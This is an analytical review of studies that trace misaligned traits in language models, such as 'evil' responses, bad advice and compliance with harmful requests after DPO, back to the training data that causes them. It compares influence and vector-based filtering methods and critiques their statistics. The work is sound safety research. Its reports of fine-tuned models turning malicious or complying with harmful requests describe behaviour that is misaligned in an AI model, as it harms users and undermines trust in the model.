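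On the arithmetic data, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, probably because a problem's topic affects the projection more than a mistake does. Suppose a correct answer to a problem about a robbery projects to 3 on the "evil" direction, a correct answer to one about hair clips projects to 1, and a mistake adds 0.4. The vector filter then ranks the correct robbery answer (3) above the wrong hair-clip answer (1.4). If the model would answer both problems correctly, the projection difference is 0 for the robbery answer and 0.4 for the hair-clip answer, so ranking by projection difference puts the wrong answer first.

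This may explain why Kowal and colleagues cite arithmetic as a case where projection difference worked well and the vector filter didn't. Elsewhere they describe projection difference as less reliable than the influence-based methods on such data. Projection difference can work on this dataset and still be weaker than Concept Influence, so the two descriptions are consistent.

Based on these results, Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient-based methods when the training data and the evaluation questions come from very different domains, and projection scores when the domains are close. The evidence for the first recommendation is thin. Two of the four datasets are far from the evaluation questions, but one of them, insecure code, barely produced the "evil" trait on Qwen and didn't produce it on Llama, which leaves arithmetic as the main test. The recommendation also fits Concept Influence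 better than gradient-based methods in general, because ordinary influence, which also uses gradients, did worse on Llama than the methods that use the concept direction.

Another limitation of the comparison is that only the gradient-based methods use the fine-tuned model. Concept Influence might therefore do better on arithmetic because it uses information about what the model learned, rather than because it uses gradients. Computing the vector filter on the fine-tuned model's activations would help separate the two explanations. Kowal and colleagues list a more systematic comparison of original and fine-tuned models as future work.

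Before using the vector filter on an unfamiliar dataset, an investigator can test it by writing flawed versions of a few dozen responses from that dataset and comparing their projections onto the concept direction with those of the originals. The comparison would show whether the flaw changes the projection at all. It would catch a complete failure like the one on arithmetic, but it wouldn't show which examples cause the trait.

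### How much the labels explain

Because half of each dataset is flawed, a method can do well in these experiments just by separating flawed responses from sound ones. Suppose a method ranks all 50 flawed examples above the 50 sound ones but orders the examples within each group at random. Removing its top 20 would lower the flawed share from 50% to 37.5% (30 of 80), removing its bottom 20 would raise it to 62.5% (50 of 80), and training on only its top 20 would raise it to 100%. We would expect the trait score to move in the right direction each time, even though the ranking contains no information about which flawed examples do the most damage.

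This makes the results for the top 10 to 20% less surprising. The comparison is between a model trained on mostly flawed data and one trained on a half-flawed mixture. The two models were also trained on different amounts of data, and Kowal and colleagues describe no runs on random subsets of the same size.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a later study, leaves out the sound half of the data and fine-tunes models on 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education. Two of its authors also worked on Concept Influence, but it uses only ordinary influence, with EK-FAC, and a simpler score, the cosine similarity of gradients. Its main model is a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. A judge model rated responses to 44 questions from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and the misalignment rate is the share of responses that scored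 below 3.

After training on all the career advice, the misalignment rate was about 45%. Removing a random 20% hardly changed it. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. All of these examples were bad advice, so the ranking must contain information beyond the label.

Paulo and colleagues tested whether the ranking was informative throughout, not just at its two ends, by dividing the examples into ten equal groups by influence and training a separate model on each. The model trained on the most influential group had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a model trained on a random tenth of the data, and the model trained on the least influential group had a rate about 20 points lower. Misalignment generally rose with influence across the groups, though not at every step.

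One of the most influential responses tells a person who asks about digital marketing courses to avoid formal education and post on social media at random. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer who asked for an advanced one. A judge model rated how wrong and how overconfident the advice was. These ratings correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by them changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence did. Models may learn some bad advice more readily, which could explain part of the effect. Training on the least influential 20% of the data also reduced the rate of bad answers about careers, from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

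Paulo and colleagues then trained on a mixture of half good and half bad advice, the design Kowal and colleagues used. They compared EK-FAC influence with WildGuard, an existing classifier of harmful text that doesn't estimate influence. WildGuard separated bad advice from good with an area under the curve of 0.9998, where 1 is perfect, while EK-FAC scored 0.9171. But when they removed 20% of the data and retrained, the two methods changed the misalignment rate by similar amounts, with a slight advantage for EK-FAC. EK-FAC removed fewer bad examples, but the ones it removed contributed more to misalignment.

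On purely bad career advice, the same classifier did much worse. Removing the 20% it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the 20% it rated least harmful raised the misalignment rate only to about 47%. When half of a dataset is flawed, a method that detects harmful text can therefore look as good as one that estimates influence.

Concept Influence may outperform ordinary influence because it is better at ranking examples by the damage they do, or only because it is better at separating flawed responses from sound ones. Separating them would still be useful, but a text classifier could also do it, and Kowal and colleagues don't compare their methods with one in this experiment. Repeating the experiment on the flawed halves alone would distinguish the two explanations.

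The study of bad advice also shows why random subsets matter. Training on a random 5% of the examples could produce a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on all of them, so a higher rate from a selected subset doesn't by itself show that the selection found harmful examples. The evidence for attribution comes from comparing subsets of equal size. Training on the most influential 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size gave only 20%.

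### Queries, judges and training runs

Kowal and colleagues used the same five high-scoring responses as queries for ordinary influence and Concept Influence, so the choice of queries doesn't obviously favour either method. It could favour both over the projection scores, which use no queries, because the queries came from the same questions used to measure the result.

This advantage is probably small. Paulo and colleagues computed influence from 22 of their 44 questions, evaluated the retrained models on all 44, and found almost the same relationship between influence and misalignment as with the full set. Queries from one category of question also worked for the other categories, though slightly less well than for their own.

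Using only responses that show the trait also leaves their topic and phrasing in the gradient, but an investigator can remove some of this even without a concept direction. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and weighted each response's gradient by how far its score sᵢ lay from the question's average s̄:

∇φ = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄) ∇log p(yᵢ | q)

Here yᵢ is a response and q is the question. Suppose a malicious reply about insulin scores 1 for alignment and a helpful reply scores 9. The average is 5, so their weights are −4 and 4. Any contribution to the gradient that the two replies share, such as the effect of writing about insulin, cancels out, leaving the contrast between the malicious reply and the helpful one.

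The contrastive target addresses the same weakness of ordinary influence that Concept Influence does, but it still measures the probability of whole responses and so includes learning in every layer. Kowal and colleagues' ordinary-influence baseline averages only over responses that show the trait, which makes it weaker than it could be. Paulo and colleagues didn't test Concept Influence, so it is unclear how much of its advantage would remain against influence computed with the contrastive target.

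In their experiments, gradient similarity, which ignores the Hessian, filtered almost as well as EK-FAC. This is some evidence that replacing the Hessian with the identity, the first step in deriving the projection scores, loses little on this kind of data. The result doesn't bear on the later steps, which discard the gradients.

The trait score depends on the judge model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misalignment, rescored the same responses with different judges and different rules for what counts as misaligned. The measured misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Kowal and colleagues average the judge's possible ratings, so they do not need to choose a cut-off, but the choice of judge can still matter. The judge's instructions may matter too. Gupta and colleagues object to prompts that tell the judge the experimenter is worried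 about harm, although Paulo and colleagues removed such a phrase from their prompt and found no substantial change in the scores.

A biased judge is less of a problem for comparing methods than for measuring how "evil" a model is, because the same judge scores every retrained model. However, the judge also picks the queries for the gradient-based methods. If it gives high "evil" scores to any mention of weapons, the queries will mention weapons, attribution will find examples that promote such responses, and removing those examples will lower the score. The experiment would appear to work even if the model's malice hadn't changed. Using different judges to pick the queries and score the retrained models would reduce this risk.

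Small changes in score may also have nothing to do with the flawed content. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data, one set about unpopular aesthetic preferences and the other about excrement. Judges rated 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent responses as misaligned, respectively. These figures are shares of responses, not average trait scores, so we can't compare them directly with the scores of 1 and 10 for insecure code. But they show the need for a control trained only on the sound half of each dataset, to measure how much fine-tuning on that kind of material raises the score by itself.

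Two training runs on the same data can produce different trait scores. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filtering experiment, combining four initialisations of the LoRA weights with three orders of the data. Kowal and colleagues don't state how many runs they used for each trait score. If the score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points by chance. With 12 runs on each side, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about 2 points.

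Concept Influence consistently outperformed ordinary influence across datasets, traits and models, so chance is unlikely to explain its whole lead. Chance could more easily explain why a method came first on a single dataset, as projection difference did on medical advice.

### What correlations between scores can show

Scores that use the concept direction generally correlated more strongly with one another than the projection scores did with ordinary influence. The two gradient-based methods correlated at only about 0.4 on every dataset except medical advice. Kowal and colleagues conclude from this that the vector-based and gradient-based methods form two families that measure "fundamentally different notions of influence".

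But Concept Influence belongs to both families, and scores that share a component should agree more anyway. We also can't tell from the correlations which score is more accurate, because nobody knows each example's true effect.

A correlation of 0.4 between two scores only loosely limits how well either one predicts the true effects. Both could correlate with the true effects at up to √((1 + 0.4)/2) ≈ 0.84. One could match the true effects perfectly while the other correlates at only 0.4. Or both could be unrelated to the true effects and agree only because they share an error, such as a bias towards short responses.

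The correlations are even harder to interpret because half the data are flawed. Suppose each method's score correlates at 0.63 with whether an example is flawed, and the two scores are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other would be 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.4, about what Kowal and colleagues found for the two gradient-based methods. The two methods might therefore both separate flawed examples from sound ones but rank the influence of the flawed examples in unrelated ways. Computing the correlation within the flawed half would test this.

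Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from different training runs of the same model. A correlation of 0.4 between two methods is well below that range, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, though the studies used different models and data.

Retraining can also show that another model's scores are useful even when they correlate weakly with the affected model's own. When Paulo and colleagues compared scores from different models on the same examples, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for careers and education. They warned that these correlations might mislead because the true influence of each example was unknown, and retrained each model using scores from the others. The other models' scores often retained a substantial part of the effect, but they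 usually had less effect than the model's own, so scores computed on the affected model are preferable.

### Grouping influential data by SAE feature

A list of influential examples doesn't reveal what they have in common. Kowal and colleagues therefore grouped the examples using features from a sparse autoencoder, each of which has a short description of the text that activates it. An example belongs to a feature's group if the feature's activation on it exceeds 0.1, and the group's influence is the total over its members:

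T_j = Σ I(z), over all training examples z that activate feature j

One example can belong to many groups.

Kowal and colleagues illustrate the method with Qwen fine-tuned on the opinions data, using the response about revenge mentioned earlier as the query. The top features for ordinary influence included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. The top features for Concept Influence included slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories, criminality and criticism of society. Flawed examples contributed almost all the influence of these features.

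Kowal and colleagues see this as evidence that ordinary influence matches incidental words in the query. That explanation fits the legal terms, because the response mentions free-speech laws. But the response doesn't mention tax or food, so the tax and food features can't be matching its words. They may reflect noise, or some connection in the model that the descriptions don't capture. Either way, the features from ordinary influence are less relevant to the trait than those from Concept Influence, though a single query is weak evidence.

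In the same comparison, the top feature for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top feature for ordinary influence. This ratio has no useful meaning, because the two scores have different units. Ordinary influence estimates a change in the log-probability of a response, while Concept Influence estimates a change in an activation along v. Doubling the length of v would double every Concept Influence score, and therefore the ratio, without changing how the examples rank. It would be fairer to compare the share of each method's total influence that comes from its top features.

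The features also don't come from the model under study. Kowal and colleagues say they used a layer-20 sparse autoencoder for "Gemma-3-9B Instruct" and cite Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). But Gemma 3 comes in sizes of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, 2026). They probably used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, for which *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released sparse autoencoders at layers 9, 20 and 31.

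Whichever Gemma model was used, the features describe how Gemma represents the training text, not how Qwen does. Kowal and colleagues present them as a way to sort text into themes, not necessarily the best way, and they are acceptable for that. But they can't show that Qwen learned a representation of conspiracy theories or used one in its response about revenge. Features from Qwen itself would be more informative about this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders trained on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, at layers 11 and 15.

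Vetter and colleagues also found that training data can match the theme of a behaviour without reliably causing it. They identified features that changed when they fine-tuned models on harmful advice, and confirmed by steering that some of these features could produce misaligned responses. They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated such features, and found many stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another language model had written from the same content did change its behaviour. The format or wording of the data therefore mattered as well as the theme.

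Kowal and colleagues' training data already have a question-and-answer format and cause misalignment, so their groups are more likely to contain real causes. To test this, they removed whole groups from the opinions data, starting with those for the most or least influential features, until they had removed at least a chosen share of the examples, and then retrained Qwen. Choosing groups by Concept Influence changed the "evil" score more than choosing them by ordinary influence did, in both directions. The difference was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

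Between 25% and 50% removal, Concept Influence seems to have had a larger effect without removing many more flawed examples. Its advantage in finding those examples appeared mainly after more than half of the data was gone, so it can't fully explain the larger effect. Concept Influence may have picked the more damaging flawed examples, which would be evidence of the within-group ranking that the main experiment can't isolate. But this evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and the difference could also be due to variation between training runs.

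Kowal and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that Concept Influence concentrates influence in fewer and more meaningful features. The top 20% of its features covered about 70% of the training examples, compared with about 50% for ordinary influence. However, a feature's score is the total influence of the examples it activates on, which favors features that activate on many examples. A feature that activates on 1,000 examples with an average influence of 1 scores 1,000, while one that activates on 10 examples with an average of 50 scores only 500. The wide coverage may therefore mean that the top features are broad, and removing all the examples a broad feature activates on discards many harmless examples along with the harmful ones. Ranking features by average influence per example would put the second feature first, and retraining without its 10 examples would show whether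 removing fewer examples can reduce the trait as much.

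## Filter-and-retrain experiments on real post-training data

Half the examples in Kowal and colleagues' four datasets were deliberately flawed. The data used in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, normally has a far smaller share of harmful examples, and nobody has labelled them. Without labels, an investigator can't calculate precision, so retraining is the main test.

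### Keeping the safest part of a human-written dataset

Kowal and colleagues ran this test on OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), a collection of over 10,000 conversation trees that people wrote and rated. About 2–3% of the data is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base, a model without assistant training, for one pass over the English part. They avoided the newer Qwen2.5-7B because its base version already followed instructions well, which left little for fine-tuning to improve.

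They ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to the "evil" trait and trained only on the safest ones. They measured capability with MTBench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations.

| Training data | "Evil" score (0 to 100) | MTBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.5 | 38 |
| Whole dataset | about 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by the vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The vector filter gave the best result and took the least computation of the four methods. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence when very little data remained, though the difference was smaller than the error bars. It did better once more than 10% remained. The vector filter's success fits the results on planted data, since toxic messages are often openly hostile, like the flawed opinions on which projections also did well.

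The range of "evil" scores is very small. Training on the whole dataset raised the score by 1.8 points out of 100, and filtering with the vector prevented 1.5 points of that increase. Three fully malicious responses in every 200 could account for a 1.5-point difference. Kowal and colleagues don't say whether their error bars include variation across repeated training runs or only across repeated responses.

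They also don't describe a model trained on a random 5% of the data. One pass over 5% of the data is about a twentieth of the training, and they report that the "evil" score rises with the amount of data, so such a model might also score close to 0.8. The MTBench result doesn't rule this out, because models trained on small subsets often do well on capability. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, models trained on a random 5% scored only 2 to 5 points lower than models trained on the 5% that LESS selected.

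A base model could get a low "evil" score just because it responds badly to all questions. That doesn't explain the lower "evil" score of the model trained on the safest 5%, since its matching MTBench score indicates that it holds a conversation as well as the fully trained model. Comparing methods at the same fraction is also fair, since each model then trains on the same share of the data.

### Removing and switching preference pairs in OLMo 2

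Xiao and Aranguri worked with a larger dataset and a clearer behaviour. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that included a harmless formatting instruction, and Xiao and Aranguri's vector represents this change. OLMo's developers made the 378,341 preference pairs in the DPO data by sampling responses from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them. The accepted response in each pair was the one with the highest grade, and the rejected response was chosen at random from the rest.

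The grader sometimes preferred a harmful response to a refusal, although nobody had planted harmful examples in this data. In Xiao and Aranguri's web article on the work, one of the pairs closest to the vector has a prompt requesting a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance. The accepted response is the poem, and the rejected one is a refusal. In a pair near the bottom of the ranking, the accepted response is a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

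They compared the vector with three other rankings:

- LESS, adapted to the DPO loss. Its target was the same 150 prompts that produced the vector, each with a harmful response marked as accepted and a harmless one as rejected.
- A judge model, GPT-5-mini, which rated the toxicity of both responses. The score is the accepted response's toxicity minus the rejected one's.
- A random order.

For each ranking, they took the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs (0.8%, 3.2% or 7.9% of the data). They either removed them or switched their labels, so that the rejected response became the accepted one, and then repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint.

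The test used 120 prompts from a log of real user conversations, with 100 responses to each. GPT-5-mini rated every response, and a rating above 50 out of 100 counted as harmful. A human annotator agreed with its verdict on 90.6% of a sample of 500. With the data unchanged, 7.63% of responses were harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after each change to the data.

| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
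|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Judge model | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

All three methods beat random selection at every removal size, so each ranking contains information about what caused the behaviour. LESS and the judge model did better than the vector when Xiao and Aranguri removed 3,000 pairs, but the vector did best when they removed 30,000. The main reductions they report, 63% from removing pairs and 78% from switching them, both come from using the vector on 30,000 pairs.

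The gap between methods shrinks when each one removes its best number of pairs. With removal alone, the vector reached 2.86% by removing 30,000 pairs, LESS reached 3.10% with 12,000, and the judge model reached 3.48% with 3,000. The judge model achieved nearly the same result as the vector with a tenth of the pairs. Someone who wants to read the responsible examples as well as delete them would probably prefer the judge model's shorter list.

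### Do gradients get worse at scale?

Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the order changes because gradient methods measure how sensitive the loss is to individual examples, and this measurement becomes noisy for training pairs that are less like the target. Activation similarity reflects meaning, so they expect it to remain reliable further down the ranking.

The results don't fit this explanation well. If the LESS ranking were pure noise after the first 12,000 pairs, the next 18,000 would be close to a random sample, and removing them should have left the harmful rate near 3.10%. Instead it rose to 5.78%. For the ranking to have caused this rise, these 18,000 pairs would have to include many that teach the model to refuse. Switching their labels would then have taught it to comply, so the rate should have risen after switching too. It hardly changed, from 2.57% with 12,000 pairs switched to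 2.51% with 30,000.

The 5.78% may therefore be due in large part to chance in a single training run. The published 95% intervals are narrow (±0.2 to ±0.5 points), but they come from resampling the 120 prompts and don't cover variation between training runs.

The random removals give a rough estimate of that variation, because removing at most 8% of the data at random should change little. The three runs had harmful rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%, compared with 7.63% for the unchanged data. These four figures have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1 point. This estimate is based on only four runs, and the variation could be smaller at lower harmful rates.

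By this measure, LESS's 1.4-point lead over the vector after removing 3,000 pairs could easily be chance. The vector's 2.9-point lead after removing 30,000 is harder to dismiss, as is LESS's 3.8-point lead after switching 12,000, the largest difference between the two methods in the experiment. These two clearest differences favour opposite methods, so they don't support a simple rule that activations work better at scale.

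Switching labels also gave unexpected results at the smaller sizes. At the start of standard DPO, switching a pair's labels exactly reverses its gradient, so we would expect switching to have about twice the effect of removal. With 3,000 pairs, switching had a smaller effect than removal under every ranking. With 12,000 pairs from the vector's ranking, removal gave 3.30% and switching gave 6.33%. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs is needed to overcome the noise. This can't be the whole explanation, since removal adds no correctly labelled pairs and still worked better. Repeating each condition with several random seeds would show how much of the pattern is real.

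Some independent evidence suggests that activation-based selection does relatively better at larger scale. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) selected up to 2.5 million training examples from pools of up to 5.8 million. Many recent selection methods did worse than random selection, and some got worse as the pool grew. A method based on weighted averages of a model's activations consistently beat more complex ones. At a smaller scale, Xia and colleagues had found the opposite: selection by activations barely improved on random selection, and LESS always did better.

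However, both studies selected data to improve performance on chosen tasks, while Xiao and Aranguri removed data to reduce a behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri also kept the pool fixed and varied only how much they removed. Pool size and removal size could matter for different reasons.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using gradients, because LESS and the vector have different targets. The vector could have an advantage because of its target, as the argument for Concept Influence would imply, or because it uses activations. Running Concept Influence on the same preference pairs would separate these explanations, but Xiao and Aranguri didn't include it.

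### Capability after retraining

OLMo 2 almost never complied with these requests before DPO, so anything that weakens DPO as a whole should also lower the harmful rate. Capability tests can detect such weakening. DPO raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.8% to 72.5%. When Xiao and Aranguri removed the vector's top 30,000 pairs and retrained the model, the harmful rate fell but the GSM8K score was 72.9%. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, also stayed within the margin of error.

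Switching 30,000 pairs did weaken DPO. The GSM8K score fell to 68.2% with the vector's ranking and to 68.5% with a random one, so the loss came from the number of labels reversed, not the choice of pairs. The random switch also lowered the harmful rate from 7.63% to 4.96%. Comparing the vector's 1.66% with 4.96% would be fairer, and makes the reduction about two thirds instead of 78%.

The retrained models also refused slightly more safe requests. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate was 6.8% with the unchanged data, 9.2% after removing the vector's top 30,000 pairs and 11.2% after switching them. The random rankings gave 8.8% and 10.8%, so this side effect also depends little on the vector.

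### Removing whole source models

Twenty language models wrote the responses, so Xiao and Aranguri also looked for the models that contributed most to the behaviour. For each ranking, they calculated the share of each model's accepted responses that appeared in the top 3,000 pairs and picked the four models with the highest shares. They then removed every pair in which either response came from one of the four, and repeated DPO. The rankings included the bank of vectors, which compares a pair with all 150 difference vectors and keeps its best match.

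| Ranking | Source models removed | Accepted responses from these models | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of vectors | InternLM-2.5 20B and 7B, Gemma-2 27B, GPT-4o | 92,622 | 1.17% |
| Vector | InternLM-2.5 20B and 7B, Gemma-2 27B and 9B | 99,004 | 2.33% |
| Judge model | Yi 6B, Tulu-2 7B, Mistral 7B, MPT 7B | 32,099 | 3.03% |
| LESS | InternLM-2.5 7B and 1.8B, Yi 34B and 6B | 49,159 | 3.28% |

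The bank reduced the rate by 85%, to 1.17%, the lowest in the study. GSM8K scores were between 70.3% and 74.2%, so the models kept their gains in mathematics.

This experiment is a weak comparison of the rankings, though, because the amounts of data removed differ so much. The bank's four models wrote about a quarter of the accepted responses, while the judge model's four wrote less than a tenth. Xiao and Aranguri don't report a run that removes the responses of four randomly chosen models, which would show how much of the effect comes from the amount of data removed.

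Removing source models is also imprecise. InternLM-2.5 20B had the highest share under the vector's ranking, but only 1.87% of its accepted responses were in the top 3,000, compared with 0.79% for an average model. Over 98% of the responses the experiment removed from that model were therefore outside the top 3,000.

The bank did much worse at choosing individual pairs. Removing its top 30,000 left a harmful rate of 4.52%, compared with 2.86% for the vector. Its success with source models may reflect which models happened to rank highest, since its list differs from the vector's only in having GPT-4o in place of Gemma-2 9B. The 1.2-point difference between the two lists' results is about what two training runs could produce by chance. The source-model result is still useful to a developer, because checking 20 sources is much easier than checking 378,341 pairs.

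### Behaviours that filtering doesn't remove

With real data, there may also be no small set of examples responsible for a behaviour. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee searched OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data for the examples that cause seven behaviours, including bold formatting, a politically liberal lean, refusal and telling users that their feelings are valid. To save compute, they trained a version of the model with LoRA on about 25,000 examples. They ranked the data with a linear probe, activation similarity, EK-FAC influence and a judge model, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

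Filtering reliably reduced only one behaviour, refusal. For most behaviours, none of the rankings did better than removing the same number of examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", so removing the top-ranked 10% should have been enough to remove them, but the retrained model told users that their feelings were valid just as often. The probe seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but Rosser and Lee noticed that this model had failed to learn to act as an assistant at all.

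The same methods worked on planted data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and training on the mixture gave a misalignment rate of 18.7%. Removing a random half of the data lowered the rate to 13.9%. Choosing which half to remove with EK-FAC lowered it to 12.2%, with activation similarity to 6.1%, with the probe to 2.7%, and with the judge model to zero. Activation similarity removed slightly fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but lowered the rate much more, so the number of bad examples removed again failed to predict the result of retraining. Another reason the planted test was easier is that it removed half of the data rather than a tenth or a quarter.

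Rosser and Lee's best guess is that OLMo 3 already had most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, as parts of a general assistant character, and that almost any assistant data brings that character out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours, though not refusal. Refusal came back when they added to the coding data the examples that the probe and judge model had ranked highest for it. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier checkpoint trained on less assistant-like text. They don't rule out that the model learns these behaviours during fine-tuning, with nearly all the examples contributing.

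Xiao and Aranguri may have succeeded with OLMo 2 partly because they chose the kind of behaviour that filtering can remove. Compliance with harmful requests is the reverse of refusal, and DPO introduced it into a model that had almost none. Sycophancy or a liberal lean could be much harder to remove, however well the data is ranked.

*The Model Organism Lottery* also suggests that tests on planted behaviours overstate how well methods work. It covers 54 small models trained to have hidden behaviours using seven techniques, some of them close to a real DPO stage. How easily interpretability methods could detect a behaviour depended strongly on how it was trained in, and the methods were less capable than earlier work had suggested. The study did not test methods for tracing behaviours to training data, but concept directions rely on the same model internals that interpretability methods read.

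### One model family and one behaviour

Xiao and Aranguri tested their rankings by retraining only for this behaviour in OLMo 2 7B. They also found the behaviour in the 32-billion-parameter version, where about 25% of responses were harmful, but didn't retrain that model. In OLMo 3, they found that DPO had raised compliance with harmful role-play requests from 39.3% to 70.0%, but they didn't retrain that model either. A check with more varied formatting instructions gave similar trends, but it used only 10 prompts.

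Xiao and Aranguri attribute the narrow choice of models to a lack of open data. To repeat the experiment, researchers need the preference pairs, the checkpoint from before DPO and the training code, and they say OLMo is the only recent competitive family that comes with all three.

Later work from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works, extends the result only a little. The method and data are different, but the behaviour is again compliance with harmful requests. Goodfire reports that DPO on two open preference datasets, Dolci and Tulu 3, improved general performance but made models more likely to answer harmful requests. The examples that caused this often used a fictional setting to justify an unsafe response. Goodfire says that training on a corrected dataset improved both safety and performance. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, describes the same project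 and says that Goodfire traced part of the problem in OLMo 3 to individual Dolci pairs.

The project also found a change that nobody was likely to test for: DPO had made OLMo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. A concept direction helps with such a behaviour only after someone has noticed it. Xiao and Aranguri present clustering, which groups test prompts and training pairs with similar activation differences, as a way to notice new behaviours. However, they say in their web article that they first noticed the compliance behaviour through the unusual format of some prompts in the conversation log, and they don't claim that clustering alone would have found it.

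Xiao and Aranguri also tested their cosine score only on preference pairs. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected response to subtract, and reinforcement learning has no fixed set of pairs. Rosser and Lee tried a related score on supervised data, using the change in each example's activations between the models before and after fine-tuning. For most behaviours, it did no better than chance. Both the score and the behaviours differed from Xiao and Aranguri's, so either could explain the failure. Applying both scores to refusal, in a model that went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, would be a more direct comparison.

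## Evidence from image models and from language-model pretraining

Most of the behaviours that Rosser and Lee studied survived the removal of the top-ranked data. More than two years before Concept Influence, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) asked which training examples taught an image classifier a concept that it represents in a hidden layer. Their paper, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, found that such concepts also survived the removal of the top-ranked examples.

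### Removing the top images for a concept

Konz and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on a random tenth of ImageNet, or about 128,000 images in 1,000 classes. They fitted a linear probe to the activations at one layer and used the probe's predictions as the target. To score the training images, they used TRAK, a version of the influence function that compresses every gradient by random projection, which leaves a much smaller matrix to invert. Up to sign, the score is

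τ(z) = (Pᵀ∇φ)ᵀ (PᵀHP)⁻¹ Pᵀ∇L(z)

where P is the projection matrix. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds, fitted a probe to each and combined the scores. Using only five networks gave similar results.

One concept they tested was snakes, defined by ImageNet's 17 snake classes. The other was a transition from high to low spatial frequency, where fine detail meets a smooth area, as with pomegranate seeds on a flat background.

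The top-ranked images often seemed to match the concept. For the snake concept, whole snakes ranked highest in the deeper layers, and snake-like textures ranked highest in an earlier one. Konz and colleagues then removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes at the layer where both concepts were clearest. Probe accuracy didn't change for either concept, even when they removed 10,000 images, about 8% of the data. They conclude that a network learns a concept from many examples and that no single example is essential.

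### Diffuse learning or a poor ranking

The same result would appear if TRAK had ranked the wrong images, and there are some signs that it did. Each training image's score is an average over the whole validation set, where only about 1.7% of images show snakes, so the score mostly reflects how the training image affects the probe's predictions on images without snakes. Some of the lowest-ranked images for the frequency concept also contained the transition.

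Konz and colleagues note that most examples of a concept had similar scores, so removing some of them should have little effect. But the scores could be similar either because the examples matter equally or because the method can't distinguish between them.

Probe accuracy may also be too insensitive to detect a loss. The researchers removed snake images from the network's training data but not from the probe's, so the probe still learned from them. A network never trained on snakes might still learn to represent scales and curved bodies from other reptiles, and a new probe could combine these features to recognise snakes. For the frequency concept, the validation set had only 20 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of 5 percentage points.

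A network's features can also change even when its accuracy doesn't. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) reports that when researchers delete training data and retrain an image classifier, the new model can lose some features and gain others.

A direct test would remove all the snake images by label, without using TRAK. The training data contained 2,187 of them, well below the 10,000 images that Konz and colleagues removed in their largest test. If probe accuracy stayed the same without any snakes, no ranking of snake images could have lowered it, and the diffuse explanation would be right for this measure. If accuracy fell, the snake images would be a removable cause, and TRAK would have missed enough of them to hide the effect. Fitting a probe to an untrained network would show how accurate the probe can be without learned features.

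Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, avoided the problem of a poor ranking by measuring the effect of each removal exactly. They studied an image model fine-tuned to recognise individual gorillas and fitted a probe for sex to its activations. The probe reached an area under the curve of up to 0.91 on gorillas left out of both the fine-tuning and the probe's training data. They then refitted the probe once for each gorilla, leaving out all of that gorilla's images. No removal changed the area under the curve by more than 0.016.

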